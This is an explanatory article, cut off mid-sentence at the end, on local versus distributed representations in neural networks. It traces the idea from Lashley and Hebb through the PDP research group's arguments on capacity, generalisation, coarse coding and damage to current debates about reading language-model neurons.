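# Distributed representations in neural networks and how their distributedness has been measured

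## Local and distributed codes in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple computing elements, called units, that pass numbers to one another. It can represent a concept such as *dog* in two ways. In a local representation, one unit stands for dogs and is active only when the input contains a dog. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for dogs, and other patterns over the same units stand for cats, trout and other concepts. Psychologists and computer scientists who built models of memory were using the term "distributed representation" by 1981, and researchers now apply it to the networks behind large language models. Many codes are neither purely local nor thoroughly distributed, and researchers have several competing measures of where a given network falls between the two.

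### Four animals in four units

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, set out a vocabulary that is still current. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that particular connection) and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result on. In symbols, the activation $a_i$ of unit $i$ is

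$$a_i = F\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j\Big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The function $F$ is often a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum exceeds some value and 0 if it does not. Units commonly come in layers: an input layer, an output layer and, between them, hidden units, which exchange numbers only with other units of the network. The activations of all the units in a layer on one input, written as a list, are that layer's activation vector.

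Take a network with a hidden layer of four units, each either on (1) or off (0), and show it one picture at a time of a cat, a dog, a trout or a shark. The hidden layer could use either of these codes:

| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Trout | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Shark | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

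Under the local code, an output unit that should fire for dogs needs a connection only from the second hidden unit. The distributed code distinguishes the animals just as well, but each hidden unit is on for two animals, so the output unit has to combine more than one of them. It can do this with weights of (1, 0, 1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5. A dog then gives a sum of 2, a cat or a shark gives 1, and a trout gives 0, so only the dog exceeds the threshold.

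The distributed code can be ambiguous when two animals appear together. Suppose a hidden unit turns on if either animal would turn it on. Under the local code, a cat and a shark give (1, 0, 0, 1), which identifies both animals. Under the distributed code, they give (1, 1, 1, 1), but a dog and a trout give the same pattern, so it doesn't identify which pair is present.

In the distributed column, the first unit is on for mammals, the second for small animals, the third for large animals and the fourth for fish. So *mammal* has a unit of its own, but *dog* does not. Geoffrey Hinton points out in his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that every neuron must represent something, and that the code is local with respect to whatever that neuron represents. He uses "distributed" to describe a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons, and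 compares it to "moving", which also makes sense only relative to something else. The toy code is distributed with respect to the four animals. A unit need not have such a convenient meaning. In networks that learn their own weights, the hidden units stand for nothing in advance, and what they come to represent depends on the training (Rogers and McClelland, 2014, *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*).

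### The two-part definition

*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the standard definition of a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity and each unit takes part in representing many entities.

In a distributed representation, each item must be represented by a pattern of several active units, and each unit must take part in representing several items. If each of the four animals had two units of its own, eight in all, every animal would be a pattern over more than one unit, but each unit would still stand for a single animal, so the code would be local with redundant units. If the layer had only two units, one for mammals and one for fish, each unit would take part in representing two animals, but no animal would have a pattern of several active units, and the network could not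 tell a cat from a dog.

Local and distributed codes are harder to tell apart in a working network than in a table. In many local models activity spreads, so the unit for *chimpanzee* partly activates the units for similar concepts. One concept then activates many units, as it would under a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues concede that in some models the distinction almost disappears. The remaining difference is that the local network has one particular unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept, a place to attach something arbitrary such as its name. Counting active units therefore cannot show which kind of code a network uses.

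### From the engram to the PDP volumes

The idea of distributed representation is older than the term. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent decades looking for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. He trained rats to find their way out of mazes and then damaged parts of their brains to try to remove the memory, but he never found its location, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Karl Lashley*. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarises two conclusions from his 1950 article "In Search of the Engram", that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex and that memory traces are not isolated connections between inputs and outputs. Frustrated by the evidence, Lashley wrote that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible", in a passage reproduced in the encyclopedia entry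 *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*.

Rumelhart and McClelland credit Lashley with the essence of distributed representation because he insisted that "there are no special cells reserved for special memories". But they find him too radical and too vague, and they reject as overstated his doctrine that broad regions of cortex are interchangeable. His lesion experiments don't prove that no cells are reserved for particular memories. A rat with several separate copies of its maze memory would also have remembered the maze after losing one, and separate copies are a redundant local code.

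In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a concept is a cell assembly, a large group of neurons with strong connections to one another. According to the teaching notes *Cell Assemblies (CAs)*, if a few neurons in an assembly become active they activate the rest, and the activity can continue long after the stimulus has gone. Assemblies form through learning, because the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. The simplest version of this Hebbian rule is $\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,a_i\,a_j$, where $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the connection's weight, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two neurons, and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. Hebb's proposal was more a speculation about the brain than a working model. An assembly spreads a concept over many neurons, but it fully meets the 1986 definition of a distributed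 representation only if different assemblies share neurons.

Working models followed in the late 1960s and the 1970s. These were associative memories, which return one stored pattern when they receive another. David Willshaw worked at Edinburgh between 1967 and 1972 with Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins on memories that would store information, in Willshaw's words, "in a nonlocal fashion". One inspiration was the hologram, because each part of a holographic plate carries information about the whole image. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model of memory.

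A small case shows how two memories can share one set of connections. Rumelhart and McClelland use the example of a network that learns to go from the sight of a rose to its smell, and from the sight of a steak to its smell. Let four units carry the sight, with activations of +1 or −1, so that the rose looks like $p = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the steak like $q = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. Call the smell patterns $r$ and $s$. Hebbian learning of both pairs, with $\eta = 1/4$, sets the weight from sight unit $j$ to smell unit $i$ to

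$$w_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_i\,p_j + s_i\,q_j).$$

Show the network the rose again, and smell unit $i$ receives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(r_i \sum_j p_j p_j + s_i \sum_j q_j p_j\Big) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(4\,r_i + 0) = r_i.$$

The network recalls the smell of the rose exactly, even though every weight is the sum of a rose part and a steak part. Recall is exact because the two sights are uncorrelated, meaning that the products $q_j p_j$ add up to zero. If they did not, the recalled smell would include some of the steak's smell.

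James Anderson in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland developed memories of this family during the 1970s, and in 1981 Hinton and Anderson collected much of the work in *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* (updated edition 2014). Their opening chapter describes two ways to build a system that recognises many items. One is to have an internal unit for each item. The other, which they call "distributed representation", is to let each unit respond to many items, so that the pattern across units identifies the item even though no single unit does. They add the condition that only one item is present at a time, which avoids the difficulty with the cat and the shark. The book also included chapters by Jerome Feldman and Scott Fahlman in which individual units and connections did correspond to individual items and links.

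According to its preface, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP) grew out of that volume. A discussion group began meeting in San Diego in January 1982 and expected to finish a book in about six months, but the resulting two volumes appeared in 1986. Rogers and McClelland say a PDP model uses tens to thousands of units to approximate states that may in reality involve up to tens of billions of neurons, so its units are not meant to represent single neurons.

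### Local at one scale, distributed at another

Because of Lashley's doctrine, advocates of distributed codes had to explain why damage to different parts of the brain impairs different abilities. Hinton and colleagues argue that distributed codes are consistent with this fact, because a brain or a network still needs separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures. Within a module, representations are distributed, so two mental images are alternative patterns over the same units. They describe such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

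Modules also help a network represent two things at once. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, a network needs both concepts active together, which is hard if both are patterns over the same units. The chapter's solution is to use one group of units for the agent, the one who does the liking, and another for what the agent likes. Either group can hold a pattern for any item, so the items remain distributed and only the roles are tied to particular groups. The same solution works for the toy network. With two banks of four units, a cat chasing a shark is (1, 1, 0, 0) in the first bank and (0, 0, 1, 1) in the second, and a dog chasing a trout no longer has the same pattern.

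Any measurement of a concept's distributedness therefore has to specify which units it covers. The cat in the chase activates half the units in the first bank, but only a quarter of the eight units across both banks.

### Neurons in a language model, and three tools

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces, or tokens, and keep one activation vector for each token as it passes through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately and contains a layer of hidden units. Interpretability researchers usually call these hidden units the neurons of a language model, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,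 2026) uses the same definition.

An MLP neuron has an input side and an output side. On the input side it computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. On the output side, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron adds that number times one fixed vector to the stream. If $x$ is the residual stream, $a_k$ the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ its fixed output vector, the whole MLP block amounts to

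$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \sum_k a_k\,v_k.$$

In many recent models $a_k$ can be negative as well as positive, and the neuron then pushes the stream the opposite way.

Researchers examine such networks with three tools in particular. One is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from activation vectors. The dog detector with weights (1, 0, 1, 0) does the same job. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

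An *ablation* switches a unit off, or fixes its value, to see how the network's output changes. Switching off the first hidden unit of the toy network removes only the cat from the local code, but under the distributed code it prevents both the cat and the dog from reaching a threshold of 1.5.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to express activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, or a fixed pattern across the units, so an SAE can find features that no single unit represents.

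### Reading a network unit by unit

If each concept in a language model had its own neuron, a researcher could label every neuron once and then read the model by checking which neurons are active. If concepts are patterns over many neurons that also serve other concepts, a label on one neuron is incomplete, and the researcher has to find the patterns first. Much interpretability research has assumed the second case. Anthropic (2025), for example, described its approach as finding interpretable features first and only then tracing how they interact. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this first step is mostly unnecessary and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Others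 dispute Cammarata's broader claim, including inneratom-ai (2026), who finds in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token.

The distinction between local and distributed codes may also be less sharp than it seems, because individual units in a distributed code can still represent meaningful concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Similarly, no unit in the four-unit network's distributed code means *dog*, but a reader who knew that one active unit meant *mammal* and the other *large* could work out the animal.

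## Why concepts were spread over many units: the 1980s arguments

Hinton and colleagues concede at the start of their 1986 chapter that a local code is easier to understand and build. They write that a more complicated code is worth considering only if it is more efficient or has useful properties that a local code can't conveniently provide. They therefore argue for distributed codes on the basis of what shared units make possible. They also grant that certain local networks have several of the same advantages. Most of the benefits arise only when the items represented are of a particular kind.

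### Counting patterns

A layer of $n$ units can represent $n$ items under a local code. If every unit is either on or off, the same layer has $2^n$ different patterns, and if exactly $k$ units are on at a time it has

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

patterns. For 100 units, that means 100 local items, about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ patterns of any kind, and 75,287,520 patterns with exactly five units on.

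Samengo and Treves (2001), in *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, put the waste of a local code in terms of information. If each of $N$ binary units responds to one stimulus of its own, the layer only ever uses $N+1$ of its $2^N$ states, one for each active unit and one in which every unit is silent. When there are $p$ equally common stimuli, the units provide on average

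$$I = \frac{N}{p}\log_2 p + \frac{p-N}{p}\log_2\frac{p}{p-N}$$

bits about which stimulus is present. With 32 stimuli, five local units provide 0.99 bits out of the 5 that identify the stimulus. Five units that give every stimulus its own on-off pattern provide all 5. The difference comes from how often the units are on. A binary unit carries a full bit if it is on half the time, but only 0.20 bits if it is on for one stimulus in 32.

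The usable capacity is far lower than these counts, for several reasons. Many of the patterns are nearly identical: with five units on out of 100, every pattern has 475 neighbours that differ from it by a single swapped unit, so one small fault turns one item into another. The rest of the network also has to respond correctly to the patterns, and an output unit with 100 incoming weights cannot give an arbitrary answer to each of 75 million of them. And the counts assume that the layer holds one item at a time. (How many features a layer can represent when several are active together is a separate problem, which interpretability researchers study as superposition.)

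In *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky worked out what happens when a memory holds several symbols at once. In the memories they analyse, each symbol is represented by an arbitrary set of units. Storing a symbol switches on all of its units, and a symbol counts as present if all of its units are on. Once enough symbols are stored, some absent symbol will have all of its units on by accident. They call such a symbol a ghost. In the four-animal code, storing the cat and the shark together switches on every unit, so the dog and the trout become ghosts.

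Suppose there are $A$ possible symbols and each unit belongs to each symbol's pattern with probability $s$. A unit exposes an absent symbol if it belongs to that symbol's pattern and none of the $m$ stored symbols has switched it on, which has probability $s(1-s)^m$. A ghost appears when all $N$ units fail to do this, so the chance of at least one ghost is about

$$P_{\text{ghost}} \approx A\,\big[1 - s(1-s)^m\big]^N .$$

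The best choice of $s$ is $1/(m+1)$. For 2,000 units and 15,625 possible symbols, the formula allows 51 symbols at once with the risk of a ghost below 1%. Rosenfeld and Touretzky measured 48 in the working memory of an existing system of that size, whose patterns averaged about 28 units. A local memory with 2,000 units could hold 2,000 symbols at once, but it could not represent the other 13,625. The distributed code is therefore better when there are many possible items and only a few are in use at once.

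### From chimpanzees to gorillas

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues argue that a network with distributed representations makes this inference automatically. It stores the new fact by changing the weights from the units that are on for *chimpanzee*, and since many of those units are also on for *gorilla*, the change affects both.

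The size of the effect depends on the overlap, which a small example can show. Let three units be on for every ape and four more units stand for one species each, so that a chimpanzee is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a gorilla is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). All seven feed an output unit for "likes onions", with weights that start at zero. The network learns by the delta rule, which McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, use in their model of memory. It changes each weight in proportion to the error:

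$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(t - y)\,a_j$$

where $t$ is the correct output, $y$ the actual output, $a_j$ the activation of the sending unit and $\eta$ a small constant. Teaching the network that chimpanzees like onions ($t = 1$) raises the weights from the four active units to 0.25 each. Its output for chimpanzees is now 1, and its output for gorillas, about which it has learned nothing, is 0.75.

Suppose the network is then taught that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions ($t = 0$), and is trained on all three facts until its outputs are correct. The shared weights fall to 0.1, the chimpanzee's own weight rises to 0.7, and those of the gibbon and the orangutan go to −0.3. The output for gorillas drops to 0.3. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions as well, the shared weights would have settled at 0.3 and the output for gorillas would have been 0.9. The weights therefore reflect whether liking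 onions is common among apes or peculiar to chimpanzees. This works only because the patterns have one part that is the same for all apes and another that tells them apart. Hinton and colleagues state this as a requirement, since patterns that are merely similar would not be enough.

The same overlap does harm when the items are unrelated. If *umbrella* shared the three ape units and had one of its own, the network would also give 0.75 for umbrellas liking onions. Psychologists call this interference, and it arises from the same arithmetic as generalisation. A designer can prevent it by choosing orthogonal patterns, like those for the rose and the steak, but then nothing learned about one item carries over to any other. Sparse codes are a compromise, because two random patterns with five of 100 units on share an average of 0.25 active units, whereas two with 50 on share 25. Rolls and Treves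 (1990) found that sparse coding increases the number of independent associations that a simple network of linear neurons can store.

Local networks can also generalise by spreading activity between units, but this requires an extra process and connections that encode which animals are alike. Distributed codes need no extra process, but they do need patterns whose overlaps match the real similarities between animals. Hinton and colleagues describe choosing these patterns as one of the hard problems that remain.

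### Recall from partial or faulty cues

People can often name an intelligent actor who is also a politician, and may do so even if part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer finds a stored item by its address, so it needs a way to get from the description to the address. If the description may contain errors, the computer can't discard every item that fails to match one of the cues, and it has to search at length for the best fit.

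In a distributed memory, the description is itself part of the pattern. It activates some of the units, and the connections among units fill in the rest of the pattern. McClelland and Rumelhart demonstrated this with eight units, each connected to all the others. They presented the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1) ten times and adjusted the weights with the delta rule. Units with the same sign in the pattern came to excite each other, and units with opposite signs came to inhibit each other. When they then supplied only the first four values, the other four units settled at +0.4, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, all with the correct sign. When they supplied the whole pattern with the last value wrong, the last unit settled at +0.1, well below the +0.5 that the same input would have produced in an untrained network. After the network learned a second pattern with the same weights, its response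 to the first was unchanged.

That second pattern was orthogonal to the first. In a harder test, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a 24-unit network on 50 distorted examples each of a dog, a cat and a bagel. Eight units represented the name and 16 the appearance. The typical dog and the typical cat looked alike, with a correlation of 0.5. After training, the network could recall the right appearance from each name and the right name from each appearance. But when given only a part of the visual pattern that dogs and cats shared, it produced a blend of the two.

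This kind of recall has no sharp boundary with invention. The network reconstructs a pattern from weights that many other patterns have also shaped, because no copy of the pattern exists while it is inactive. A pattern can therefore be stable because the network was trained on it, or because it fits well with several others the network was trained on. Hinton and colleagues think this resembles human memory, in which people can't always tell a recollection from a plausible reconstruction. The delta rule also can't store every set of patterns perfectly. Perfect storage requires each unit's input to be a weighted sum of the other units' activations, with the same weights for all the patterns in the set, and many sets don't meet this condition.

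### Accuracy from imprecise units

Suppose a layer has to represent the position of a dot in a square. A local code would divide the square into small, non-overlapping zones and give each zone a unit. Hinton and colleagues show that large, overlapping zones give a more accurate code with the same number of units, a method they call coarse coding. Each unit is on if the dot lies anywhere in its zone, or receptive field, so a single active unit indicates the position only roughly, but the combination of active units indicates it precisely.

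To measure accuracy, move the dot in a straight line and count how often the code changes. It changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, which happens twice for each zone on its path, once on the way in and once on the way out. Let there be $n$ circular zones of radius $r$ with their centres scattered at random. The dot passes through a zone if the zone's centre is within $r$ of the path. In a square with sides of length 1, those centres lie in a strip of width $2r$, so a path across the square meets about $2nr$ zones and the code changes about $4nr$ times. In a cube, the centres lie in a tube with a cross-section of $\pi r^2$, and the code changes about $2\pi n r^2$ times. In $k$ dimensions the cross-section of the tube grows as $r^{k-1}$, which gives the general result for the accuracy $a$:

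$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}.$$

Under a local code, the accuracy is only $n^{1/k}$, the number of zones along one side of the space. With 1,000 units, and ignoring edge effects, the codes compare as follows.

| Space | Local code | Coarse code, $r = 0.1$ | Coarse code, $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square ($k = 2$) | 32 | 400 | 800 |
| Cube ($k = 3$) | 10 | 63 | 251 |

Doubling the radius of the zones doubles the accuracy in two dimensions and quadruples it in three. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. In one dimension, the radius has no effect on accuracy.

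Overlapping coarse cells can also reduce the number of units needed for a given precision. In an example from Hinton's lecture, three overlapping arrays of square cells replace a grid of 900 fine cells, each a third as wide as a coarse cell. The fine grid needs 900 units, but the three arrays have 100 cells each, so they need only 300 units to locate a dot just as precisely.

Coarse coding fails when the layer has to represent many features at once. If several dots fall in the same zones, the active units no longer show how the dots are arranged. Coarse coding can locate a single dot accurately but is poor at separating two dots that are close together. As a rule of thumb, a zone should be no wider than the usual distance between features present at the same time. If the features are so dense that even the units of a local code would be on about half the time, coarse coding can only make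 the representation less accurate. It also fails when the zones are nearly as large as the whole space, although crowding usually becomes a problem before zones reach that size.

The code also has to be useful to the rest of the network. Neighbouring positions activate many of the same units, so they tend to have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding works only if the right response to a feature is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is usually true of positions in space at a fine enough scale, but not of the spelling of words, since *cat* and *cot* have unrelated meanings.

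### Damage and relearning

Hinton and colleagues chose the mapping from spelling to meaning as their test case because it seems to strongly favour local codes. If each word has its own unit, words with similar spellings can easily have unrelated meanings. They replaced the word units with "word-set" units, each of which responds to a set of words, such as those that begin with a certain letter. A word's meaning is a set of semantic features, or sememes, each with its own unit. Each active word-set unit supports every sememe of every word in its set, and a sememe turns on only if all the active word-set units support it.

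All the correct sememes then turn on, but a wrong one may do so by chance. If a share $q$ of all words have the sememe, each set contains $w$ words and each word activates $u$ sets, the probability of a wrong sememe is

$$f = \big[1 - (1-q)^{\,w-1}\big]^u .$$

With $q = 0.01$, $w = 200$ and $u = 100$, the error probability is about 1 in 2 million, although the layer has only half as many units as there are words. The probability rises to 0.16 if the sets grow to 400 words. If the sets stay at 200 words but one word in ten has each sememe, an error is practically certain. Distributed codes can therefore handle arbitrary pairings, but only if each word has a small share of the possible sememes.

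To study damage, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units on 20 three-letter words with random meanings. It learned to give the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 tests, each with one word-set unit removed, the network made 140 errors, spread over several different words. A local network, with one unit for each of the 20 words, would have lost one word completely, which amounts to 500 errors in 10,000 tests if each word comes up equally often. Of the 140 errors, 83 gave exactly the meaning of another word, because the sememe units reinforced one another and shifted a damaged pattern towards a familiar one. Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with brain damage may read *peach* aloud as "apricot".

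The middle layer had as many units as there were words, so this network used no fewer units than a local code with one unit per word. A local code with two units per word would also have survived the loss of any one unit, but it would have needed 20 more units.

Hinton and colleagues also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the word-set units, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was lower here because they made the network respond faster.) The network then relearned the words much faster than it had originally learned them from the same accuracy. When they left a few words out of the retraining, errors on those words also fell substantially, even though the meanings were random, so the retrained words gave no clue to the meanings of the omitted ones. Hinton and colleagues call this spontaneous recovery "a qualitative signature of distributed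 representations", because a network with one unit per word would not show it. *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, a modern re-implementation, reproduces the effect after setting half the weights to zero at random. Retraining on 18 of the 20 words partly restored the other two.

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) explained the recovery mathematically for linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Damage shifts the weights in a random direction. Relearning $n_2$ associations in a network with $n$ weights cancels the part of the shift that affects those associations. On average, that part accounts for a fraction $n_2/n$ of the shift's squared length. The weights end up nearer their old values, so the expected squared error on the other associations falls by the same fraction. Relearning 90 out of 100 associations removes 90% of the expected squared error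 on the remaining ten if the network has 100 weights, but only 9% if it has 1,000. The effect requires overlapping inputs, because if each input had its own unit, relearning one association would not change the weights used by another.

Stone and Jupp's proof does not cover networks with nonlinear hidden units, such as the word network itself. In such networks, the amount of recovery also varies considerably with the location of the lesion, according to *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, which describes retraining a damaged network that maps spelling to meaning.

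### The family-tree network

In most of these demonstrations the researchers chose the patterns themselves, which left open whether a network could find useful ones on its own. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested this with two families of 12 people, one English and one Italian. The family trees had the same shape, so each person had a counterpart in the other family. Twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) connected the people. Hinton wrote each fact as a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person. He counted a person and relationship with several correct answers, such as Colin and his two aunts, as one case, which gave 104 cases. He trained the network on 100 and held back four.

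The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Its input was deliberately local, with one unit for each of the 24 people and 12 relationships. This made every pair of people equally similar at the start, so the input contained no information about who was related to whom. The person units fed a group of six units, and the relationship units fed another group of six. Six units were too few to give each of the 24 people a separate unit, so the network had to represent people as patterns across the group. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and an output layer of 24, one for each person.

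Hinton trained it by back-propagation. The network starts with small random weights and produces an answer for each case. The total error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c\sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2,$$

where $y_{j,c}$ is the activation of output unit $j$ in case $c$ and $d_{j,c}$ is the activation it should have. Working backwards from the output layer, the procedure calculates how $E$ would change with each weight $w$, and it then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$. Hinton repeated this for 1,500 sweeps through the 100 cases. He also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large and the result was easier to interpret. By the end the network got all 100 training cases right.

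The weights into the six person units showed what each had come to represent. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. The input included neither generation nor branch. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other.

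None of the six units encoded the first person's sex. Hinton explained that this information was of no use. An aunt is female whoever's aunt she is, so the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units did nothing but predict it. He expected that encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful if the list of relationships had included *spouse*.

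Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random weights. The network got all four held-out cases right in one run and three of four in the other. An answer counted as right if the correct person's unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. Direct associations between first and second persons could not have produced these answers, because the first person of each held-out case had appeared only with other second persons in training. But the evidence consists of only eight test answers. Hinton also based his account of the units on inspecting their weights, and did not switch off the generation unit to see whether the network stopped distinguishing parents from children.

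The experiment nevertheless filled a gap in the argument for generalisation, because the network learned on its own a set of patterns whose overlaps matched the structure of the families. As in the four-animal code, no unit stood for an individual, but a single unit could encode a shared property such as generation.

### Two patterns in the same units

The main drawback of a distributed code is that it becomes ambiguous when a layer represents two things at once. If some units encode colour and others encode shape, a yellow triangle and a blue circle activate the same four units as a blue triangle and a yellow circle. The active units don't show which properties belong together, which is known as the binding problem. Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* compares codes by how many items they can hold simultaneously, and gives "unlimited" for local codes, "several" for sparse ones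 and "one" for dense ones.

Separate role modules, like the two banks of units in the cat-and-shark chase, keep the two patterns apart. But the same animal then has a different pattern in each role, and the network needs a way to link them. Hinton and colleagues suggest adding groups of units that translate between a general pattern for an item and its pattern in each role. Such a network can still represent only one chase at a time unless it has several copies of all the groups. Hinton and colleagues see a parallel with people, who also seem unable to process more than a few structures of the same kind at once.

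Another remedy is a conjunctive unit, which responds to a combination of properties. Such units are sometimes necessary even when only one item is present. Suppose a network has to accept *wig* and *leg* as words but reject *weg* and *lig*, and has one unit for each letter in each position. The decision unit adds up the weights of the letters. The weights for *wig* and *leg* have the same combined total as those for *weg* and *lig*, because both pairs contain the same letters in the same positions. So the two words can't both exceed a threshold that neither nonword reaches. Adding a unit for *wi* and one for *le* solves the problem.

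Giving every combination its own unit would take many units, but conjunctive units can themselves be coarse, each responding to several combinations. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. Six units encode the individual properties, and a seventh is on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Together, the seven units distinguish all 18 displays of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about the identity, position and spatial relationship of two objects on a four-by-four grid, which allowed 62,400 possible displays. After training on about a quarter of the displays, the network answered roughly 95% of questions correctly for familiar objects in new positions, and about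 85% for objects it had never seen. A more standard learning algorithm made about twice as many errors. O'Reilly and Busby do not think such units solve the whole problem, and suggest that the brain also uses attention to process one object at a time.

Tensor products are a more systematic form of the same idea. Each role has a pattern of its own, and the network multiplies every unit of an item's pattern by every unit of its role's pattern. It then adds up the results for all the items. Take the four-unit patterns for the cat, $c = (1,1,0,0)$, and the shark, $s = (0,0,1,1)$, and let the chaser's role be $a = (1,1)$ and the victim's role $b = (1,-1)$. A cat chasing a shark is

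$$T = c\,a^{\top} + s\,b^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which needs eight units, one for each entry. A shark chasing a cat gives a different table, with the top two rows and the bottom two exchanged. To find out who is chasing, the network multiplies the table by the chaser's role and divides by 2, and $\tfrac{1}{2}Ta = (1,1,0,0)$ is the cat. The recovery is exact because the two role patterns are orthogonal. If they overlapped, some of the shark would appear in the answer. With the local role patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first column holds only the chaser and the second only the victim, so separate role modules are a special case of the tensor product.

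The drawback is that the number of units needed equals the size of the item patterns times the size of the role patterns, and it multiplies again each time one structure becomes part of another. A network may also avoid the superposition problem by becoming less distributed. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition* (2014) reports that a network which had to hold several words at once learned local codes for letters and words. Supporters of local codes have used this finding in their reply to the PDP group.

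## What "distributed" can mean

The advantages that the PDP group claimed for distributed codes come from several properties. Using several units for each concept makes a code resistant to damage, using each unit for several concepts gives it capacity, and having patterns that partly match allows it to generalise. A code can have one of these properties and lack another, but researchers have used "distributed" for all of them. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, argued that the two terms describe neural codes poorly and that a better taxonomy might resolve some of the disputes about these codes.

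### Spread, sharing, equipotentiality and composition

The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what the uses of "distributed" have in common. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he observed that researchers had found distributed representations in many different places and described them in equally varied ways. His 1991 analysis, summarised in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, distinguishes "extended" representations, which use many units for each item, from "superposed" ones, which represent several items with the same resources. His encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, also lists equipotentiality. The 1986 chapter adds a fourth property, composition.

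To define these properties exactly, write a code as a table with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and enter 1 wherever the unit is on for the item. The *spread* of an item is the number of 1s in its row. The *sharing* of a unit is the number of 1s in its column. Counting by rows and counting by columns must give the same total, so for $p$ items and $n$ units

$$\text{mean sharing} = \frac{p}{n}\times\text{mean spread}.$$

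If there are more items than units and every item turns on at least one unit, then at least one unit must respond to more than one item, even if each item turns on only one unit.

Lashley used the term *equipotentiality* for his doctrine that parts of the cortex are interchangeable. A code is equipotential if any sufficiently large part of the representation can be used to identify the whole item. The smaller that part can be, the more equipotential the code is.

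*Composition* means that an item's pattern is the sum of fixed patterns for its features. If $a(\cdot)$ is the activation vector for an object, a code that composes colour and shape satisfies

$$a(\text{green square}) - a(\text{red square}) = a(\text{green circle}) - a(\text{red circle}),$$

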